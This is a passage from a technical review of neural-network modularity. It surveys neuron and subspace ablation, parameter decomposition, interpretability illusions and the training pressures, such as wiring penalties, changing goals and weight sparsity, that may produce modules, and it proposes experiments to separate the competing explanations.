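The choice of categories may also matter. Biology and history questions can both require recalling a fact, and a biology question can also require arithmetic. A model could therefore have separable mechanisms for recall and arithmetic without one for biology. The results for code neurons fit this explanation, since Han and colleagues put code and arithmetic in the same domain and found that the two share neurons.

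Later evidence that topics are separable is weaker. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, silenced sets of about 4% of the neurons in a 27-billion-parameter model. Without its "ecology" neurons, the model still identified a critical threshold in a text about collapsing ecosystems but labelled the subject biophysics. Without its "tipping point" neurons, it labelled the subject "Ecological Nonsense", which suggests broader damage than the loss of one concept. Nordfors does not describe how he chose the neurons, and the demonstrations are selected examples.

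### Separating the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary these factors one at a time within one model family. Qwen2.5 is a good choice because both studies used it, at sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The problems should combine every subject with every kind of reasoning. For example, an arithmetic problem might describe a clinic with 12 patients that admits 5 more, or a party with 12 seats that wins 5 more. The same clinic and party could appear in questions about how someone feels after being praised or blamed, and in questions that require a fact about medicine or politics. To use attribution, researchers would also need a version of each problem with a different answer.

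They would then select neurons by average activation and by attribution, ablate 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% of them in the same way, and test the model on new problems. Random neurons from the same layers would provide the baseline. The explanations predict different results:

- If the categories matter most, damage should follow the kind of reasoning rather than the subject, whichever selection method the researchers use.
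- If selection matters most, attribution should reveal separable subjects that average activation misses.
- If the fraction matters most, both methods should show selective damage at 0.1% that fades by 2%.
- If model size matters most, selective damage should appear only in the larger models.

Testing the explanation from training data requires training new models. Researchers could train two small models on the same English texts, but in one of them give every word in the biology texts a token used only in those texts. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, neurons whose removal selectively harms performance on biology should form only in the model with separate tokens. Separate tokens would not be necessary if such neurons formed in both models, and would not be sufficient if they formed in neither.

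## Does the answer depend on whether we divide neurons, directions or parameters?

The null result for academic subjects covers only single neurons, so a model could still separate subjects along directions that combine many neurons. These directions are hard to search for because every layer has infinitely many, and a flexible enough search might find a separation that the network never uses.

### From reordering units to skewing the space

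Saha and colleagues organise the search by how much freedom it has. They multiply the list of activations at one layer, $h$, by a square matrix $Q$ and cut the result into three blocks:

$$
Qh = (z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}).
$$

The first block should contain what the network needs for function A, the second what it needs for function B, and the residual block everything else. To ablate function A, they set $z_A$ to zero and multiply by $Q^{-1}$ to return to the original units. They try three kinds of matrix:

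- A *permutation* only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
- An *orthogonal* map rotates the space without changing lengths or angles, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces.
- An *invertible* map can also stretch and skew the space, so the blocks need not be perpendicular.

To limit how much an invertible map can distort the space, they bound its condition number, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any direction divided by the smallest.

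Skewing can matter when signals lie along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose a layer with two units carries a signal $a$ along the direction (1, 0) and a signal $b$ along (0.6, 0.8). If $a = 4$ and $b = 5$, the activations are (7, 4), and later layers recover $a$ by subtracting three quarters of the second activation from the first. Setting the second unit to zero removes $b$, but later layers then compute $a$ as 7. No rotation can remove each signal cleanly, because the two directions are not perpendicular. An invertible map with these directions as its axes can subtract $b$'s whole contribution, (3, 4), and leave (4, 0), from which later layers still compute $a$ as 4. The map's condition number is only 2.

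Saha and colleagues train $Q$ for a recurrent network together with two linear readouts. One readout must produce the answers to task A from $z_A$, and the other must produce the answers to task B from $z_B$. They then ablate each block at every time step while the network performs new trials.

### Results in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 cognitive tasks. Two of these tasks have no computational steps in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. The double-dissociation scores, which subtract the larger unintended loss of accuracy from the smaller intended one, were:

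| Division | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that pointed at random would be right 20% of the time. The score would therefore not normally exceed about 0.8. The softplus networks come close to this maximum. The tanh networks reach more than half of it, but only along directions.

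For softplus, the invertible map scored slightly lower than the rotation, even though every rotation is also an invertible map. The scores are therefore only what the search found, and may be lower than the best possible score for each kind of map.

Driscoll and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that tanh networks separate their computations along perpendicular subspaces instead of units. The score of 0.37 for rotations supports them, but the rise to 0.47 suggests that some of the separation is not perpendicular. A different task gives stronger evidence of this. Ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, with a cue for which to report. Permutations and rotations scored near zero with subspaces of every size, whereas invertible maps scored about 0.28 with 15 dimensions for each function. Average accuracy after each ablation was:

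| Subspace removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, which gives a score of 0.28. Because guessing is right half the time, the score could hardly exceed 0.37, so 0.28 is fairly high. The last row shows that removing the residual lowers accuracy on each function by about 15 points, so the two functions also rely on something they share.

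Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and did the same for colour. The predictions accounted for about three quarters of the variation in signal strength, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore predict a signal well even when the network's accuracy barely depends on it.

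The method failed on pairs of tasks that share computations. For example, when one task was to compare two stimuli and the other was to compare them after a delay, the best score was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. We should expect low scores here even if the networks have modules, because the delayed task includes the simple comparison. Removing a memory module might impair only the delayed task, but no part serves only the simple comparison. A score of zero may therefore mean that the two tasks share a module, as Driscoll and colleagues' account of shared steps would predict.

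### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues state in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation". But in their experiments on these models, they test retrieval and do not remove a subspace from a running model to see which abilities it loses.

For vision, they rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles. They trained $Q$ to place images of the same scene close together in a content subspace and images in the same style close together in a style subspace. For each test image, they found the 99 nearest images in each subspace. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the nearest images in the style subspace included 1.1 times as many style matches as those in the content subspace when $Q$ was a permutation, 7.2 times as many when it was a rotation and 16.1 times as many when it was an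 invertible map. The nearest images in the content subspace included 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3 times as many content matches as those in the style subspace. Most other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNets showed little separation of style.

The language experiments used paraphrases, which share a meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. In Pythia-410M, with an invertible map, the semantic subspace retrieved only 6% as many grammatical matches as the syntactic subspace when counting only the single nearest sentence. The syntactic subspace retrieved 34% as many paraphrases as the semantic subspace.

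This is evidence that a linear map can extract the two kinds of information from different blocks. It provides little evidence about causal modularity, particularly because the activations usually came from the second-to-last layer, after which the model has little computation left. Paraphrases also share many words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, so the semantic subspace may partly encode vocabulary. They name behavioural tests as the natural next step. One such test would remove the syntactic subspace from a middle layer and check whether the model loses subject-verb agreement but can still answer questions about word meanings.

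### Can a learned map invent a module?

Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test whether a flexible map would separate anything it was given. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps' scores averaged 0.261 in this test. Random maps that stretched the space by the same factors scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. In Swin-Base, training with random content and style labels left the retrieval ratios close to 1. The method also correctly failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, since the content determines the category.

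Flexibility alone therefore does not produce these separations, but a more specific illusion could still occur despite the controls. In the earlier three-unit network from Makelov and colleagues, a direction that mixed an idle unit with a dormant one seemed to carry the input, although the network normally used neither unit. That test copied activity from one input to another, but mixing units in the same way can also produce misleading results in an ablation test.

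Suppose a network has five hidden units and must reproduce its input $x$ at two outputs. Two idle units, $i_1$ and $i_2$, copy $x$, but no later unit reads them. Two dormant units, $d_1$ and $d_2$, are always zero. A fifth unit, $w$, also copies $x$, and the outputs are

$$
y_1 = w + 2d_1, \qquad y_2 = w + 2d_2 .
$$

Both outputs normally depend only on the unit $w$, so this network does not compute them separately. But suppose $x = 2$ and we remove the direction in which $i_1$ and $d_1$ increase together. Their activations change from 2 and 0 to 1 and −1, so $y_1$ falls to 0 while $y_2$ stays at 2. Removing the matching direction for $i_2$ and $d_2$ reduces $y_2$ to 0 and leaves $y_1$ at 2. The two directions are perpendicular, so a rotation can make them separate axes, and removing each in turn gives a perfect double dissociation between outputs that normally depend on the same unit.

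Testing on new inputs would not expose the illusion, because it occurs for every value of $x$. Random maps would almost never find these directions, and training maps on shuffled answers would not favor them. A better check is to discard the part of each direction that later weights map to zero. In this network, only $d_1$ and $d_2$ would remain, and removing them changes nothing. Saha and colleagues could apply the same check by discarding any directions that both the recurrent and the output weights map to zero.

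Their results may not be of this kind, because their training rewards subspaces for containing the answers rather than for having large effects when removed, and because the method did not separate tasks that share computations. But they saved several versions of each map and kept the one that best separated the tasks on an approximate test, which could favour misleading directions.

The directions a search finds can depend heavily on its training objective. *Whose Effect Is It?* compares copying one part of a model's state from another input with copying the whole state. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction to copy, often finds such parts when its training rewards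 larger effects. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, copying a learned direction in the last state before the output had about three times the effect of copying the whole state. Changing only the objective, to match the whole state's effect, removed most of the excess across the models studied.

In six small models, the study found 4,630 places where copying the whole state had no clear effect in the expected direction, but learned directions had an effect in 4,300 of them. Researchers who report a learned module should therefore also report the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. But this comparison cannot detect every illusion. For example, copying the whole hidden layer of the five-unit network from an input of 6 changes the first output to 6, and so does copying only the misleading direction.

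An untrained network is also a useful baseline. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a finding from the CausalGym benchmark that distributed alignment search finds causal effects at every stage of training, including at initialisation. None of Saha and colleagues' controls uses an untrained network. They could repeat the retrieval experiment on one. The recurrent networks would need a different control, because a network that cannot do either task has no accuracy to lose and always scores zero. They could leave the recurrent weights random, train only the output weights, and see whether the method still finds a double dissociation.

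### Decomposing the parameters

A mechanism may extend over several layers, but a subspace belongs to only one, so parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. The reasoning, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises it, is that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

Earlier methods that learn masks assign whole weights to a task, whereas parameter decomposition can split a single weight between several mechanisms. For example,

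$$
\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}
+
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The first component on the right responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the second only to their difference. We can therefore delete the second component without changing the output when the inputs are equal, and the first when they are opposite. Every weight in the original matrix contributes to both components, so no mask over whole weights could separate them.

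*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. The method splits a network's weights into components that must meet three requirements. They must be *faithful*, meaning that they add up to the original weights. The network must need as *few* of them as possible for any one input. Each must also be *simple*, which in practice means that it involves few directions and few layers.

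During training, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output for each input. It then runs the network with only the top contributors and adjusts the components so that the output stays the same. The researchers tested it on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One represented features in superposition, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such computations over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms of all three, with small errors.

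Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition required too much computation for larger networks and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical version and applied it to slightly larger models. This version builds mechanisms from simple matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. It also trains a second network to predict which of these matrices the original network needs for each input.

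*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Like the 2025 version, it requires that fully or partly removing any combination of unneeded subcomponents preserve the output. Only removing them all together would be too weak a test, because a decomposition could pass by using a separate component for every training example that produces the right output by itself, plus another that makes the total match the original weights. Such a decomposition would be a lookup table rather than a description of the network. The 2025 version tried random combinations during training, and the 2026 version made the test stricter by adding an adversary that searches for the combinations that damage the output most.

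They decomposed 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each token. Those in the attention layers typically span several heads, which is further evidence that heads are not the natural units. But using only the subcomponents marked as needed raises the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training.

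The decomposition also fails the stricter test when the adversary can search for longer. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Removing the wrong combination of subcomponents marked as unneeded can therefore severely distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference that would almost never matter in practice. They do not yet know how much robustness is enough.

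Parameter decomposition methods assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and their training rewards decompositions that use few. The low number of subcomponents per token is therefore weak evidence of modularity by itself. A fairer test would measure how much accuracy drops when a decomposition is held to a given level of sparsity, and compare this with the drop for a network with shuffled weights.

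To test causal modularity, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it writes to so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them.

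This is a very narrow function, and arithmetic or grammar would probably involve many subcomponents. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for studying such functions with less compute, because it recovers only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts. Researchers could use it to find the subcomponents for arithmetic and for grammar, remove each set in turn, and fill in a damage matrix.

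### Part of the network or part of the description?

A critic could object that a module in a rotated basis exists only in our description. Neurons are better candidates for real parts, because most networks apply their nonlinear functions to each neuron separately. A ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate these activations by 45 degrees, apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. The network's computation therefore depends on the axes along which the ReLU is applied.

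Nonlinearities can also mix functions that were separate along directions. Suppose the units in the earlier example, where a layer represents size $s$ and brightness $b$ as $s+b$ and $s-b$, are ReLUs. When $s = 1$ and $b = 1$, later layers read both correctly. If only $b$ changes, rising to 3, the second unit's summed input is −2, so its activation is 0 and later layers read the size as 2 instead of 1. This could not happen if each property had its own unit and neither was ever negative.

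Neurons are also less arbitrary units in practice than their mixed responses suggest. Han and colleagues selectively damaged some abilities by ablating neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues mention that the research group Transluce has argued that neuron-based descriptions are more concise than people had assumed.

But the argument from nonlinearities favours neurons only where the nonlinearities act. Layers add their results to a transformer's residual stream without applying a function to each coordinate, so the argument gives no reason to favour the stream's individual coordinates. Even inside a layer, the objection depends on the inputs. If brightness never exceeds size, the ReLUs never interfere and the two directions stay separate. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how their subcomponents interact at nonlinearities, though early results suggest that the interactions are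 simpler than they might have been.

Defenders of rotated modules can point to successful interventions. If removing a subspace impairs one function and spares another, this is a fact about the network, even though a researcher had to choose the axes that revealed it. Removing the same subspace would have the same effect whichever axes were used to describe it.

The five-unit network shows the limit of this reply. The intervention on it changes one output without the other, so the two outputs are separately controllable, but they are not separately computed because both normally come from the same unit. Makelov and colleagues found that the same problem affects fact editing. A small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact by creating a pathway through dormant directions, even if the layer never stored that fact. They suggest that this explains why earlier researchers could edit facts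 in layers that did not seem to contain them. Wu and colleagues reply that effects obtained through such directions can still be meaningful (cited in *Whose Effect Is It?*).

Any direction that works reliably is enough for suppressing an ability, but explaining how the network normally produces its answers also requires evidence that the network uses that direction. For example, activity along the direction should vary with the function during ordinary use, the output of later weights should depend on it, and its effect should remain after we remove any part that does not change that output.

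Parameter decomposition also requires a choice of description. In the matrix above, dividing the weights into a sum and a difference is best if the two inputs are always equal or opposite, because each pair of inputs then needs only one component. If only one input is active at a time, dividing the matrix into its two columns is better. The weights are the same in both cases, so the best division also depends on the inputs the network receives.

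## Which training conditions produce which kind of modularity?

Two networks can give the same answers when only one is modular, so good performance does not guarantee modules. Training might still tend to produce modules whenever a task has separable parts. But if modules form only under an added pressure, such as a penalty on connections, then we can infer little from one modular network about networks trained without that pressure.

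### A cost for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, compared these possibilities in small networks that evolved by random mutation and selection instead of learning by gradient descent. Each network saw eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether both sides contained a target pattern. In 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured networks with short connections. After 25,000 generations, the results were:

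| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different clusters | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with separate units that solve each side | 0% | 39% |

The third row depends only on how the connections cluster, so it is a structural measure, although Clune and colleagues call it functional modularity. The last row is a functional measure because it counts units whose outputs give the right answer for one side. Neither row measures what happens when a part fails.

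The task had two separable halves, but networks selected for accuracy alone never split into parts matching those halves. A further search found perfectly accurate networks at many levels of modularity, so selection for accuracy did not favor the modular ones. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, report a similar result for hierarchy, which did not evolve without a connection cost even when the task was hierarchical.

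Clune and colleagues then changed the task, so that the networks had to report whether either side contained a target. Networks with a connection cost typically adapted in 3 generations, and the others in 65. This suggests that evolution could change how the halves were combined without changing the halves themselves, which would be causal modularity. The evidence is indirect, though, because the networks with a connection cost also had fewer connections to readjust. Their modules were a by-product of the connection cost, so this explanation, unlike Simon's watchmaker argument, does not require modules to be useful.

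### Why a penalty can change the graph without dividing the function

The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separable halves, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. The increase was smaller than on the two-sided task, but it could not have reflected a division of labour. Clune and colleagues found that randomly generated networks with low connection costs tended to be more modular, regardless of their performance.

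Part of the reason is that sparse graphs contain more accidental clumps. For a random graph with 100 nodes, the approximation given earlier puts the highest Q at about 0.19 if a fifth of the possible links are present, and about 0.42 if a twentieth are. The evolved networks were much smaller and had layers, so these numbers don't apply directly. But a penalty that removes links at random would still tend to raise Q.

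A penalty can also make an existing division visible without creating it. The earlier rotation network reproduces two inputs using eight weights of about 0.71, while the plain network uses four weights of 1. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, so it is lower for the plain network (4) than for the rotation network (5.66). An L2 penalty adds up their squares, so it is the same for both networks (4). Training with an L1 penalty could therefore turn a network with no clusters or specialised units into one with both. But the two functions were already separable along directions, and the penalty would only align them with the units.

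Even strong clusters may not divide the task among themselves. This happened in Béna and Goodman's digit recognisers and in the networks that Golechha and colleagues trained for clusterability.

### Units with positions in space

*Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, 2023) placed the units of recurrent networks in three-dimensional space and penalised long connections while the networks learned a simple inference task. The networks became clustered.

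Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, developed a similar method called brain-inspired modular training. It minimises

$$
\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,
$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Biases carry a similar cost.) From time to time, the method also swaps two units in the same layer if this shortens the wiring. A swap does not change what the network computes, but it changes which connections are expensive and therefore which ones later training removes. In one comparison, an L1 penalty without distances made the network sparse but not modular.

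When the network had to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, it split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. If the remaining links between the parts are negligible, this division is structural, functional and causal, because a change in one part cannot affect the other's output. The penalty had little effect on accuracy in most tests. On handwritten digits, for example, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

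The same method produced a very different result when the network learned to add two numbers modulo 59. Three separate clusters appeared, although the network had only one function to perform. Removing any one cluster reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the clusters to voters in a majority vote. The comparison is loose, because if each cluster could compute the answer by itself, removing one would still leave a correct majority. The clusters seem instead to supply partial evidence that the network has to add up.

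The best causal evidence for distance penalties comes from Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train agents to move around small grids. As they strengthened a penalty on long connections, the networks separated into modules for movement along different axes, such as left–right and up–down. When the agent had to go to one of two keys, both modules used the target key's identity at every penalty strength, because the correct direction along each axis depended on it.

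As the penalty increased, clusters in the weights also agreed more closely with clusters in the units' activity. The detection algorithm merges clusters partly to increase this agreement, so the rise in agreement is more informative than its level.

Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. In one agent trained to reach a key, this reduced up and down movements by 95%. In an agent with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced movement along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other reduced movement along its axis by only 42%. An agent that stops moving along one axis has to move along another, so these counts do not show that the other module still works well. Better evidence that it does comes from the tasks with obstacles, where the share of actions that ended in failure did not rise.

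At the penalty strength where modules emerged, the agents' average reward fell by 0.8% in the key task and by 11% to 13% in the obstacle tasks. It is unclear how much of the causal modularity came from the penalty. An agent trained without it might also control the two axes along separate directions that don't show up in its weight graph. Removing subspaces from agents trained with and without the penalty would test this.

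Penalising long connections does not always lead to compact modules. *Cortically Embedded RNNs* (2025) suggests that distributed networks may arise naturally when a brain has to solve complex tasks under wiring constraints. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that spatially embedded networks first developed a structure that followed their geometry, then lost some of that structure as they learned the task.

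### Goals that change but share subgoals

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that networks can also evolve to be modular without a connection cost if the goal keeps changing and each new goal combines the same subgoals differently, as when "left and right" is followed by "left or right". According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, these networks developed a module for each subgoal, and evolution quickly rewired the links between modules when the goal changed. With a fixed goal, networks usually did not become modular. Even one that started out modular soon gained connections that improved its performance and reduced its modularity.

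A simple calculation shows why changing goals could have this effect. Let $L$ be the sum of four left pixels and $R$ the sum of four right pixels, and suppose the goal alternates between $L + R$ and $L - R$. A network that connects all eight pixels directly to the output has to reverse four weights at each change, whereas a network with one unit for $L$ and another for $R$ has to reverse only one. This advantage disappears if the goal never changes. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gives a more general model that can be solved exactly and also suggests why changing goals speed up evolution.

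Clune and colleagues compared the effects of changing goals and a connection cost on structural modularity. A connection cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and more than slowly changing goals did. Combining a connection cost with changing goals produced the most.

Neither result necessarily holds under gradient descent. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals led to modular structure when mutations multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they added a random number to it. Multiplication keeps weak connections weak, whereas random additions soon strengthen them. Gradient descent also adds to the weights, though not at random, so the effect of changing goals has to be tested again under ordinary training.

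### Weight-sparse transformers

The most direct experiment on wiring in language models is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero.

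They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. A circuit here is a set of units and the connections between them. To find each circuit, they trained a mask to keep as few units as possible and fixed the activations of the others at their averages. When sparse and dense models had the same prediction error on code in general, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections.

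Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but worsens the model's predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this as a challenge.

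Small circuits are not necessarily modules. Deleting a circuit severely harmed performance on its own task, but a dissociation would also require performance on other tasks to remain intact. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other functions, so deleting these components could damage those functions too.

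*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports that sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the same kind of search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to produce "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. This circuit had about 30 units and was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 units for a real task of choosing "he" or "she". Some units also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model. As Drori notes, this is a fault in the search for circuits and is weak evidence about sparse training itself.

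Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. A language model described the contexts in which each removal mattered, and the researchers tested the description on new text. In two models with the same architecture, they found reliable descriptions for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training therefore gives a larger share of nonzero weights a recognisable role, but most still lack one, and a weight that has one may be only a small part of a larger function.

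Limiting activations raises prediction error much less than limiting weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons in each feedforward layer and how many could be active at once. According to the formula they fitted, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide compensates for this.

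They also tested how well short descriptions of neurons predicted when those neurons would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time for their main sparse model, 67% for an equally wide dense model and 61% for a dense model with the same prediction error, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that sparse activations make neurons more specialised, which is functional modularity. It does not show that the neurons form groups that one could damage separately.

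### How predicting text might divide functions

Han and colleagues found that damage to large language models can impair some functions more than others, even when the models were trained without a penalty on long connections. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary feedforward neurons as with the features found by sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are separate networks trained to re-express activations with few active features. Something in ordinary training may therefore divide functions.

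Conflict between the predictions a model has to make may be one condition that produces modularity. Suppose the best value of a shared weight is 1 for one kind of text and −1 for another. If both kinds are equally common and the error is the squared distance from the best value, training settles on 0, which leaves an error of 1 on each. Two units that are each active on only one kind of text can reduce both errors to zero, so training favours separate units even if it doesn't penalise connections. If both kinds of text need the same value, separate units have no benefit, and we should expect the model to share the weight.

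This resembles the account in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, in which modules arise because the same genes must produce new patterns of activity in some conditions and preserve old ones in others. It fits language models better than Kashtan and Alon's account does, because developers usually mix many kinds of text throughout training instead of switching from one goal to another. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' hypothesis about separate tokens, it predicts that a model could develop separate mechanisms for two kinds of text with the same vocabulary if they required conflicting predictions.

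Conflict doesn't always produce clusters in the weights, as the earlier gating network showed. Training a network to predict text could therefore produce functional and causal modularity without structural modularity. A wiring penalty on an indivisible task produces structural modularity without the other two.

Sparse and dense models may learn similar mechanisms. Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Sparse training may therefore have made the mechanism easier to see without creating it, though the same error could have different causes in the two kinds of model.

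### The missing comparison

The studies differ in what they varied and in the kind of modularity they measured:

| Pressure | Structural evidence | Functional evidence | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection cost in evolved networks | Higher Q | Units that solve one side | Indirect, from faster adaptation |
| Distance penalty on formulas and addition | Visible clusters | Parts with different inputs | Depends on the task |
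| Distance penalty on navigating agents | More isolated clusters | Clusters in activity | Selective loss of movement |
| Changing goals | Modular wiring | A module for each subgoal | Indirect, from quick rewiring |
| Sparse weights | Fewer connections, not clusters | More weights with a clear role | Damage to a circuit's own task |
| Sparse activations | None | Neurons with clearer roles | Small circuits for single predictions |

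None of these experiments varied data, architecture and penalty independently and then measured all three kinds of modularity. Korznikov and colleagues come closest to the necessary control, because their 35 models share the same random seed and order of training texts, but all 35 were trained on one collection of stories. The sparse and dense models that Gao and colleagues compared had similar prediction errors but needed very different amounts of computation.

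The data and the penalty may also interact. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that selecting gene networks for a second pattern of activity increased modularity more when the networks were sparse. Experiments that vary one factor at a time would miss such an interaction.

A suitable experiment would train small transformers on two collections of text with equal amounts of arithmetic and dialogue. In one collection, each passage would contain only arithmetic or only dialogue. In the other, most predictions would require both, as when a character works out how much money a friend still owes. On each collection, researchers would train narrow and wide models with no penalty, an L1 penalty, or a penalty on connection length. The models without a penalty should also have no weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight and acts much like an L2 penalty.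 Each combination would need several random seeds, and only models with similar prediction errors should be compared.

The researchers would compare Q with its value in shuffled networks that have the same number of strong weights, and fill in damage matrices for both units and subspaces. If training on separate passages led to selective damage without a wiring penalty, the penalty would not be necessary for causal modularity. If the penalty made damage more selective for units but not for subspaces, it would only have aligned an existing division with the units. If it raised Q equally for both collections without making any damage more selective, it would have changed the graph but not the functions.
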